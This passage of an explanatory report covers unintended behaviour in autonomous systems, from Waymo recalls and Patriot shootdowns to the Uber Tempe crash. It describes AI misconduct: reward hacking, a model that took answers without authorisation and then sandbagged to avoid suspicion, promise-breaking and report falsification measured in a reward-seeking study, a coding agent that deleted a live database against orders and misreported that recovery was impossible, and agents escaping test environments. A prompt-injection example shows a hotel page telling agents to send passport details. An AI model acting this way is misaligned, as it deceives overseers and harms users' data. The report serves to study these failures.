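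To a bystander, this would have looked like the earlier incidents, but the car had stopped correctly and moved off after a person gave it false information. Changing how the software ranks its priorities would not help if it accepted that the bus had no active signals, because the car would then have no duty to stay stopped. The NTSB's account is preliminary and does not name a probable cause, but it shows that the same failure can recur after engineers repair one fault, because another fault can also lead to it.

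In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query to assess whether the recall remedy was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, the date Waymo said it had finished the update.

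The fact that most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the software fix does not prove that the fix failed. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, whereas almost a year passed between the fix and the query. Most of the incidents could therefore fall after the fix even if they had become much rarer. An outsider would need the number of incidents and the distance driven in each period to work out the two rates, but NHTSA has kept the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. Waymo says it has improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March. Citations are also an incomplete measure, since a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a ticket, as happened in the first known incident, in September 2025.

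The dispute is also about what the requirement should be. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. On that January morning in Austin, five other vehicles passed the same bus. A fleet that passes stopped buses now and then could still meet a requirement to do better than people, but every such incident would be a failure if the requirement is to obey the law.

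### Training that rewards a proxy

Waymo's engineers could change how their software ranked two behaviours. Developers of a language model have less direct control, because they shape much of its behaviour through training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader (often an automated program) scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Faults can begin in training when the grader cannot measure what the developers want. For example, the developers may want code that works, but the grader may be able to check only whether the code passes a set of tests. Passing the tests is then a proxy, a measurable substitute for the real goal. As long as the model can pass only by writing working code, the proxy and the goal lead to the same behaviour. If the model finds another way to pass, training strengthens that behaviour too.

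Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting how the grader works instead of doing the task as intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, give the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped. Their longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), collects cases from recent models. When the evaluation organisation METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it would face. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. The model then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

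A model can also learn the wrong goal even when all its training scores are accurate. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a game-playing program for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Both goals led to the coin in the training levels, so the scores did not distinguish between them.

### Measuring whether a model serves its grader

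Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, studied a broader tendency that they call reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model infers what its grader rewards and adjusts its behaviour to match. It need not cheat, because good work may be the best way to score well. Not every model that hacks its reward is reward-seeking. The model that skips difficult tests may be following a narrow habit without representing the grader at all.

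Reward-seeking is difficult to detect by testing. When the grader rewards what the developers intended, a model trying to satisfy the grader behaves the same as one trying to do what the developers intended. Testers can try to tell them apart by stating in a prompt that the grader rewards something different, but a capable model may recognise the test. In one transcript, a model sided with users and said it did so because graders would reward this.

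The researchers therefore changed what the models treated as true by training them further on invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. Some documents described a grader that preferred list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python. Others described an opposing party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, that preferred explicit loops, which do the same job in more lines. The researchers trained a second copy of the model on documents with the preferences reversed. They used about 4,600 documents per party for each set of preferences. None of the documents showed an AI model acting on the preferences, so neither copy had an example to imitate.

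Both copies then did the same programming tasks. If *f* is the use of list comprehensions, the measure is

grader gap = rate of *f* when the grader prefers *f* and the other party opposes it − rate of *f* when the grader opposes *f* and the other party prefers it

If one copy used comprehensions in 80% of its answers and the other in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap would mean the other party had more influence.

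The design needs an opposing party because, in preliminary experiments with only one party, models transferred a preference from one authority to another. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must endorse European law, and began using comprehensions. Likewise, a model might adopt the grader's style because it infers that users want that style too. It can't make that inference when the documents state that users want the opposite.

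For the main coding results, Højmark and colleagues converted the rates to log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. This makes changes from different starting rates comparable. A rise from 50% to 60% equals a rise from 90% to about 93% on this scale, because each multiplies the odds by 1.5.

To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified which party each copy had been trained to please. They also tested a version that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to hack its rewards. This version's average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less in a second reward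 hacker, based on the model Kimi K2.5, but Redwood had already judged that this model had learned the hacking less thoroughly.

The main experiment used saved versions (checkpoints) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in favour of the grader tended to grow as reinforcement learning continued. Gaps between other parties changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

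Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents state that the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents state that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
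| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any invented documents, so the documents that favoured finishing the task did not make an honest model dishonest. The opposite set caused the large change by making the model keep its word when honesty appeared to earn the reward. A second evaluation, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports for a regulator, showed the same pattern.

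These checkpoints had received no safety training, so the figures do not measure how often the released o3 would break a promise. The coding trend also varied between evaluations, and the researchers could not rule out that an unnoticed feature of the documents favoured one party. Still, the two copies of each checkpoint differed only in the documents they had read, and the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what those documents stated about the grader.

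This kind of fault is hard to remove by the usual method of finding bad behaviour and training against it. If a reward-seeking model breaks a promise and receives a low score, it may learn only that this grader penalises broken promises. It would then pass the next honesty test but might still break a promise where it predicted that no one would check.

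## Unintended behaviour set off by the operating environment

Floods and roadworks can lead an autonomous system into danger even when nothing in it has broken, because its engineers did not build or train it for those conditions. In ISO 21448, such conditions are called triggering conditions.

### Distribution shift

A learned component depends on the examples in its training data. Distribution shift is a difference between how often each kind of situation appears in that data and how often it appears when the system is in use. It can make the component less reliable without any change to its code.

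Suppose a camera system that finds the edge of the road makes a mistake in 1% of images of dry roads and 20% of images of wet roads. In its training and test data, 95% of the images show dry roads. The overall error rate is the rate for each kind of road, weighted by how often that kind occurs:

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%

The operator then moves the car to a city where half the images show wet roads:

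0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.5%

The error rate is now more than five times as high, although the system is no worse on either kind of road than before. The earlier figure was correct for a different mix of roads.

This is a mild form of shift, because the tester could measure both error rates in advance. If the data contain no snow, nobody has an error rate for it. The correct response to a familiar sight can also change, as when a road crew closes a lane that was open the day before. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) points out that an autonomous system can also change its own surroundings. For instance, a fleet of driverless taxis that all prefer the same quiet street will make it busy.

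A learned component may give no warning of a shift. According to *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, such components are often over-confident about inputs that were rare in their training data. The paper also explains that perception software combines sensor readings into a "world model", a continuously updated description of the surroundings. The software that chooses the car's actions has to treat this model as true, because it has nothing else to check it against. If the model shows clear road where there is a trench, a faultless decision rule will still steer the car into the trench.

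### The operational design domain and its limits

Engineers try to contain the problem by specifying the conditions in which a system may operate, known as its operational design domain. Under the car industry's definition, quoted by Leahy and colleagues, these can include limits on place, weather, time of day, traffic and type of road. Waymo's map of its Northern California domain, on file with the California Public Utilities Commission, shades an extra area that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved on 21 November 2025. Such a map shows where the vehicles may drive, but it cannot show which streets will be flooded on a given day.

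Consider an invented shuttle bus whose domain is a set of city streets in dry weather or light rain. It could run into trouble in three ways:

- **A rare event inside the domain.** A mattress falls off a lorry on a dry afternoon. The shuttle is where it should be, in weather it should handle, but its software has no good response to a mattress.
- **An unnoticed exit from the domain.** Light rain turns into a downpour, but the shuttle's rain sensor is under a bridge at the time and registers nothing. The shuttle carries on as if the rain were light.
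- **A domain that somebody described wrongly.** The first light rain after a dry month mixes with oil on the road and makes it slippery. The engineers defined the domain by rainfall, when what mattered was the grip of the tyres.

These cases need different repairs: a better response for the mattress, better detection of the limit for the downpour, and a new description of the domain for the slippery road. A monitor that compares rainfall with the permitted maximum would help with the downpour but not with the slippery road, where the rainfall is within the limit. Leahy and colleagues call for methods that can distinguish a system that has left its operating envelope from one whose model represents that envelope badly. They doubt that existing monitoring techniques, which were built for other purposes, can do this.

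Domains are also harder to define for systems that do not drive on roads. Leahy and colleagues give the example of the inside of homes, which varies in different ways from roads. An AI agent with web access is a more extreme case, because its surroundings include every page, file and message it might open.

### Floodwater in San Antonio and Atlanta

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that the floodwater swept the car into a creek in San Antonio, Texas.

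The sensors had therefore worked in the most important respect, and the fault lay in the car's response. Waymo described the defect as a tendency on faster roads to slow but not stop for a lane that might be impassable. The cause field in the filing is blank. Slowing down is sensible for a shallow puddle, and stopping on a fast road risks a collision from behind. The response may have suited most of the wet roads that Waymo's cars had encountered, but a camera shows only the surface of the water, not its depth.

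The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude further conditions in which its cars were likely to meet a flooded, higher-speed road. In effect, the company decided that it had described the domain too broadly. Four days later, its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. The restrictions were an interim remedy, and NHTSA reminded the company that it still had to describe the final one.

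The interim remedy changed when and where the cars drove but not what a car would do on detecting deep water, so it could work only if somebody knew in advance where the water would be. On 20 May, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, and another empty Waymo car got stuck in a flooded road. The company told the newspaper AJC (2026) that measures against flooding were in place but that the storm was rapid and had not been predicted. The car had left its operating domain, and nobody noticed in time. Weather forecasts cover a whole city for several hours, but an underpass can fill in minutes.

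Rachael Knudsen, who works for the newspaper, told AJC that her Waymo got stuck three times that afternoon. It entered one flooded road at normal speed, whereas the San Antonio car had slowed down. Later, under a bridge, other cars were getting through the water in the left lane, but hers took the right lane, where the water was deeper. Her car may have failed to detect the water or may have classified it as shallow, and a passenger cannot tell which. The recall also covered only faster roads, so its remedy may not have applied to flooded city streets.

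Waymo then halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, having already paused it in San Antonio. WSB-TV later reported that Atlanta's service had resumed. Halting service protects people even if nobody understands the fault, but it leaves passengers without the service on the days when the weather makes other ways of travelling hardest.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars also drove repeatedly into freeway lanes that road crews had closed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 cases in April and May 2026. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports another 11 from a later filing.

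| Date in 2026 | Entries | What the cars did | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6, in Phoenix | Drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned roadworks | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures |
| 18 May | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area | Drove between the cones that marked a closed lane | Restricted freeway driving again, then updated the software and resumed from 25 June |
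| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Entered closed lanes | Issued an update on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes |
| 9 November | 3 | Entered lanes that crews had closed with cones | Stopped driving on freeways nationwide |

Unlike the flood, the Phoenix entries began with the cars failing to recognise the closure signs. Waymo said the Bay Area entries happened because the software failed to recognise the roadworks "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second cause resembles the conflict of priorities behind the school-bus recall, and it could lead a car into roadworks even if the car had identified every cone. A closed lane usually has no traffic in it, so software designed to keep away from other vehicles may rate it as the safest place on the road.

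These events were inside the domain, because Waymo had approved its cars for freeways, and freeways have roadworks. A closure is rare for any one mile of driving but routine for a large fleet. It also affects many cars at once, since they all run similar software and meet the same cones. The 13 spring entries took place on only three dates, and seven cars made the mistake in the same area on the same day.

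The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles with the fifth generation of the driving system. The recall's software was meant to recognise roadworks better, give them more weight relative to other hazards and slow the car if it seemed to be among them. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one, but the entries resumed in the autumn. As with the school buses, outsiders lack the mileage figures needed to tell whether the entries had become rarer. The November figures also include cars with the sixth generation of the system, which the June recall did not cover.

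From 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" from repeated entries into zones where people were working. In KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026), a DMV spokesman said these entries came after earlier restrictions and corrective action, and that the ban would last until Waymo showed it had taken effective measures. He cited three cars that entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates those entries to 5 November, a day before Waymo's update, while KQED places them in the following week. In either case, Waymo's own filing records three entries after the update.

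The DMV's second reason for the ban was an incident on Highway 280. Highway patrol officers were running a traffic break, in which police cars slow all the lanes behind them, and a Waymo car tried to get past. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the car drove briefly onto the shoulder before the officers blocked it.

*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that the entries on Route 101 had caused no collisions or injuries. That is a fair point about harm so far, but a car that drives at speed past road workers is dangerous even when it misses them. On 19 November the company filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles over closed lanes. As an interim remedy, it is keeping the cars off freeways while it works on a permanent one.

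Waymo filed another recall the same day, over how its cars behave at intersections where a police officer directs traffic. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer from view. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. A human driver would assume that the officer was still there and that the order still applied. If the car's world model holds only what the sensors currently detect, it loses the order when the officer is hidden. Waymo completed a software update for this fault on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

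### The long tail of rare situations

Floodwater, ramp signs, cones and a hidden officer each needed a separate correction. Engineers call the many situations like these the long tail, after the shape of a graph that ranks situations from most to least common. Each one is rare, but there may be so many that together they account for a sizeable share of the risk.

A hypothetical fleet has 100 dangerous incidents a year. Five common situations cause ten incidents each. The other 50 come from 1,000 rare situations, each of which causes an incident once every 20 years on average.

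| Repair | Incidents it prevents each year | Share of the original total |
|---|---|---|
| One common situation | 10 | 10% |
| All five common situations | 50 | 50% |
| One rare situation | 0.05 | 0.05% |

The engineers fix the five common situations first and halve the number of incidents. About 50 more incidents occur the next year, nearly all from different rare situations. If the engineers investigate every one and repair each fault perfectly, they will have dealt with about 49 situations. The other 951 will cause 951 × 0.05, or about 48, incidents a year, so the year's repairs will have removed less than 5% of the remaining risk. At this pace, halving the risk again would take about 14 years, assuming that the fleet drives the same distance each year and that no repair introduces a new fault.

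A bigger fleet would find the faults sooner because it would meet each situation more often, but it would also have more incidents each year until it had found them. Engineers can do better by learning from near misses or by simulating situations they imagine. Simulation is also limited because, as Leahy and colleagues point out, it is logically impossible to model an aspect of the environment that nobody knows about.

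The example assumes that each repair deals with only one situation, which may be too pessimistic. A car that reliably stopped before any water of unknown depth would be safer in underpasses, at fords and beside burst water mains, including in places its engineers had never considered. The risk falls faster if each repair generalises further, but the freeway entries are discouraging, because better awareness of closures after the Phoenix incidents did not stop cars from driving between cones in the Bay Area a month later.

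Narrowing a system's operating domain, unlike repairing faults one by one, also protects against situations that nobody has imagined. When Waymo took its cars off freeways, it removed every situation that can arise only on a freeway. The protection lasts only as long as the restriction, and it requires the system to detect when it is about to leave the domain.

Even a system with a long tail of rare situations it can't handle may be safer than the alternative. Human drivers also meet situations they were never taught to handle, and they sometimes drive drunk or fall asleep. Rivers cites Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that figure is right, rare situations could account for most of the remaining risk while the total stays well below the human level. However, the figure covers the roads and weather in which the cars have driven so far, and expanding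 into new cities and onto freeways changes the mix of driving conditions.

### Hostile environments

All the estimates so far treat unintended behaviour as a chance event, but an attacker can also cause it deliberately, in at least three ways. The attacker may send false signals to a sensor, such as a counterfeit satellite signal that gives an aircraft the wrong position. The attacker may also alter an object so that a learned component misclassifies it, for example by marking a road sign in a way that a human driver would ignore. Researchers call inputs designed to cause such errors adversarial inputs. In a third method, called prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in text that an AI agent will read.

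Prompt injection exploits the fact that a language model receives both commands and data as text, whereas a conventional program usually keeps them separate. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to compare hotels, and one hotel's page contains an instruction for AI agents to send the traveller's passport details to a certain address. The agent should treat the instruction as part of the web page and ignore it. Whether it does depends on how well the model has been trained to distinguish its user's wishes from other people's words, and such training gives no guarantee.

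Any of these attacks undermines an estimate of risk, because the estimate depends on how often each situation occurs. In the camera system example, wet roads made up 5% of the images in one city and 50% in another. An attacker can raise the share of the worst situation to 100%. If a sign-reading component fails on one image in a million, a tester who draws images at random will probably need hundreds of thousands to see one failure. An attacker who has found an image that causes a failure can show it to every car that passes a junction. The rate of one in a million is correct for random images, but it doesn't predict how often the component will fail at that junction.

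Backup sensors lose some of their value when someone can interfere with two sensors at once. If two sensors each fail once in 1,000 hours, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. If someone interferes with both together, the failures are no longer independent, so the two probabilities can't simply be multiplied.

Attackers also make the long tail of rare situations more dangerous. A situation that would arise naturally once in 20 years adds almost nothing to the expected number of incidents, so a sensible team might leave it until last. But anyone who learns of it and can stage it may do so every day. If the engineers repair the fault it exposes, the attacker can look for another among the hundreds that remain. Because every car in a fleet has similar software, a trick that works on one will probably work on the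 rest.

Years without an attack are weak evidence of security, because perhaps nobody has had a reason to try. A developer can hire people to attack the system, but if they find nothing, that shows only that those people could not break it with the time and knowledge they had. It is often more useful to ask how much harm a successful attack could do. For example, an agent that can read hotel pages but has no access to passport details cannot send those details to anyone, whatever instructions it reads.

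## Unintended behaviour that arises from use, supervision and other agents

People and other machines can also cause an autonomous system to do harm that its designers did not foresee. An operator may misread which mode the system is in, trust it too much or too little, use it for a job outside its purpose, or give it more authority than the job needs. The 2004 taxonomy classes these as interaction faults. The usual safeguard is a human supervisor who should notice trouble and step in, but official investigations of three deaths in 2003 and one in 2018 describe supervisors who did not do so in time.

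### Misplaced trust in the Patriot

The Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft.

The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. As it began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming directly at them. They sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, received no reply and fired, killing both airmen. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the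 Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

The RAF's board of inquiry found many contributory factors. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. The Patriot battery had not loaded one of the sets of identification codes that coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the airspace. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, regardless of which ones Iraq was known to have. The Army had also trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

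*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. Discipline alone would not have prevented the shootdown, because the crew acted as the Army had trained them to.

They could also easily come to trust the system. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted about 41,000 coalition sorties during the campaign, so the two shoot-downs amount to roughly one in 20,000 sorties. But the Patriot made only 11 engagements, of which nine were against ballistic missiles and two, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called that rate unacceptable. A crew that watches thousands of friendly aircraft pass without incident learns how rarely the system shoots one down. When an alarm sounds, however, the crew needs to know how often alarms are right. Where friendly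 aircraft vastly outnumber enemy missiles, even rare misclassifications can cause a large share of the alarms.

The Patriot was also used for a job that did not suit its design. The Defense Science Board judged that its largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but the campaign consisted mostly of friendly flights. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked with the Patriot on and off since the late 1970s, considers that level of automation reasonable for Safeguard, because few friendly objects fly at that altitude and a nuclear war would justify great risks. The Patriot operates in lower, more crowded skies, where a mistaken classification is much more likely.

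### Mode confusion and the second shoot-down

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of radar interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters wanted the crews to prepare for a possible engagement and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Because the batteries were in automatic mode, this order caused the first available launcher to fire. The interceptor's seeker then searched for the nonexistent missile and, in Hawley's account, found a nearby US Navy F/A-18. The pilot died. Scharre (2016), however, writes in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that investigators still did not know why the interceptor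 followed the aircraft.

This is mode confusion, in which a command has an effect the operator did not intend because the system is in a different mode from the one the operator assumes. According to Hawley, the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The standby arrangement, which commanders had introduced as a safeguard, gave "ready" a second meaning. A separate command to fire would have removed the ambiguity.

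An Army board recommended reprimanding the director because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and attributed it to hindsight, since the warning signs were much clearer to people who already knew the outcome.

The Air Force, which controlled the Patriot units' operations, then required them to get specific permission for every launch, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before permission can be given. Too little trust in the system could have done as much harm as too much, but Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that the units had to stop.

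### Six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An employee in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The timings below come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

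| Seconds before impact | The driving software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and predicts no collision | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Places an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer round it | Still looking down |
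| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and begins a one-second suppression of braking | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Continues the suppression | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Watching the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

Each time the software changed the classification, it discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily into the car's path. Uber had added the one-second suppression because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the software was meant to check the hazard while the operator took over, but it did not alert the operator that the second had begun. If braking within the software's limits could no longer prevent a crash, the design did not allow hard braking just to reduce the impact. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's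 factory-fitted emergency braking whenever Uber's own software was driving.

The design therefore depended on an operator who was already watching. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. According to its data, the car was 243 feet away and travelling at about 45 mph 3.9 seconds before impact. A driver who reacted in 1.5 seconds and then braked as hard as police judged possible at the site would have stopped in about 170 feet. This assumes that the pedestrian was visible by then. She appears on the car's video only two seconds before impact, which would have left too little room to stop. But investigators who visited the site at the same hour could see considerably further than the video shows.

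According to her phone records, the operator was streaming a television show. She was on her second lap of a fixed route, and the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also described prolonged distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency", the loss of attention that develops when a machine usually works without help. Uber had earlier removed the second employee from its test cars. It had cameras that could show whether operators were watching the road but rarely reviewed the recordings. The NTSB listed the company's poor oversight and weak precautions against complacency as contributing causes.

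### What a supervisor needs

Supervision works much better when the person has time, information and practice. Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, describes Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who was on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported five American nuclear missiles. Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve more than five missiles, so he reported a malfunction. He was right, because the satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. Petrov had minutes instead of seconds to decide, and he knew something about nuclear strategy that the warning system did not use.

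A few seconds can be enough for someone who is already controlling the machine. In April 1999, an American weapons officer was steering a bomb by its camera towards a suspected radar in Serbia. Twelve seconds before impact the picture became clearer, and with three seconds left he recognised a possible church and steered the bomb into a field. He had three times as long as the Uber operator after she looked up. He also knew what the bomb was doing and had his hands on the controls, whereas she had to work out what was happening before she could act. Petrov and the weapons officer are both successes, so their cases show that supervision can work but not how often it does.

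Supervisors get less practice as systems become more reliable, because they seldom have anything difficult to do. Hawley argues that crews need long, hands-on training with hard cases, and that their trust in a system should come from experience of where it fails. Before 2003, Patriot crews had mostly rehearsed set drills. The Army later began teaching them to question the system's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that their training was still too short and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests. In 2010, the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, had found that the Patriot was too complex for its operators' capabilities and training.

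Uber put a second operator back in each car and began monitoring the operators' attention in real time. It also made two changes to the software that help even when nobody is paying attention. The software now kept an object's history after reclassifying it, and it could brake hard to soften an unavoidable crash.

### More authority than the task needs

An AI agent can do damage without breaking into anything if its user has given it powers the task does not require. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. As he documented in public posts and screenshots, he had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission. It then deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It also told him that he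 could not restore the data, but he then restored it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was introducing automatic separation between development and live databases. The agent's explanation was that it had "panicked", but a language model's account of its own behaviour is generated text and may not describe the cause.

The model could fail to follow Lemkin's order, but a login that could only read the live database would have made the deletion impossible. This is the same kind of safeguard as giving the hotel-booking agent no access to passport details. Both follow the principle of least privilege, a long-standing rule in computer security that every program gets only the access its task requires. An agent building an application needs a copy of the data for testing, but it seldom needs permission to erase the original.

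Users have reasons to grant an agent broad permissions. They often can't predict which files and tools a long task will involve, and an agent with narrow permissions stops often to ask. If it asks 200 times a day and 199 of the requests are harmless, the user may start approving them without reading, much as the Uber operator stopped watching the road. It is safer to have the agent ask only before irreversible actions and do the rest freely inside a disposable copy. Such boundaries can also fail. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments, as Reuters reported in December 2026.

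### Emergent behaviour

Engineers call a result emergent behaviour if it appears only when parts interact. For example, components that each meet their own requirements can cause harm when they interact.

Scharre gives the example of the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost nearly 10% of its value in minutes. According to the official account, a program completed a large sale in 20 minutes that would normally have taken several hours. High-frequency trading programs reacted to the sale and to one another, and prices fell rapidly. Each firm could have tested its own program thoroughly without discovering this interaction, because competitors do not share their code. Other researchers dispute how much the single sale contributed, and US prosecutors later accused a London trader of manipulating the market. The accounts agree that automated trading at least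 made the fall worse. Stock exchanges now halt trading automatically when a price drops too quickly, but Scharre observes that nobody can impose a similar halt in a war between two sides' autonomous weapons.

Identical machines can interact badly too, especially if they all depend on the same limited resource.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and to traffic lights across the city. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, according to a summary of a March 2026 public hearing by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

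The cars could handle a dark traffic light. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that they treat one as a four-way stop and that they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But a car may also request a "confirmation check" before it proceeds. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) describes the team of human "fleet response" agents who respond to the cars' requests. With so many lights out at once, the requests arrived in a "concentrated spike" and formed a backlog. Waymo acknowledged that the resulting delays added to the congestion in some cases.

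An invented fleet shows how sharply such a system can change. Suppose that 1,000 cars share a team that can answer 1,200 questions an hour, and that a car stands still until it gets its answer. On a normal day each car asks once every two hours. That makes 500 questions an hour, and the team keeps up easily. In a power cut, each moving car asks four times an hour. If all 1,000 kept moving, they would ask 4,000 questions, so a queue forms and cars stop. It settles when the cars still moving ask only as many questions as the team can answer:

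moving cars = 1,200 ÷ 4 = 300

The other 700 cars are waiting, each for about 35 minutes (700 ÷ 1,200 of an hour). The same team could have handled a fleet of 250 cars in the same power cut, because those cars would have sent only 1,000 questions an hour.

Waymo's account fits this pattern. The company had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its service, and they had worked in smaller outages. A test of one car at a junction with unlit traffic lights would have passed, because someone would have answered the car's request promptly. The fault arose because many cars together sent more requests than the available staff could answer promptly, which no single car's specification covers.

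It is unknown how many of the 1,500 cars were waiting for an answer, and a car can also stall because the traffic ahead is not moving. Waymo said the main causes of the gridlock were the size of the outage and the number of dead traffic lights. At the hearing it again cited the surge in requests, but it would not disclose how many remote staff it had for each car or how long its stalled cars had blocked the streets.

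Waymo's remedy is to send the cars information about regional outages so that they can cross junctions with unlit traffic lights "more decisively", which implies checking with remote staff less often. That should shorten the queue of requests, but it also removes a human check from some crossings. How much this reduces safety depends on how often the staff were correcting a mistake, which Waymo has not said. Staff can also introduce mistakes. In Austin, a remote assistant wrongly told a car that a school bus had no active signals.

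### Whether human-machine teams are enough

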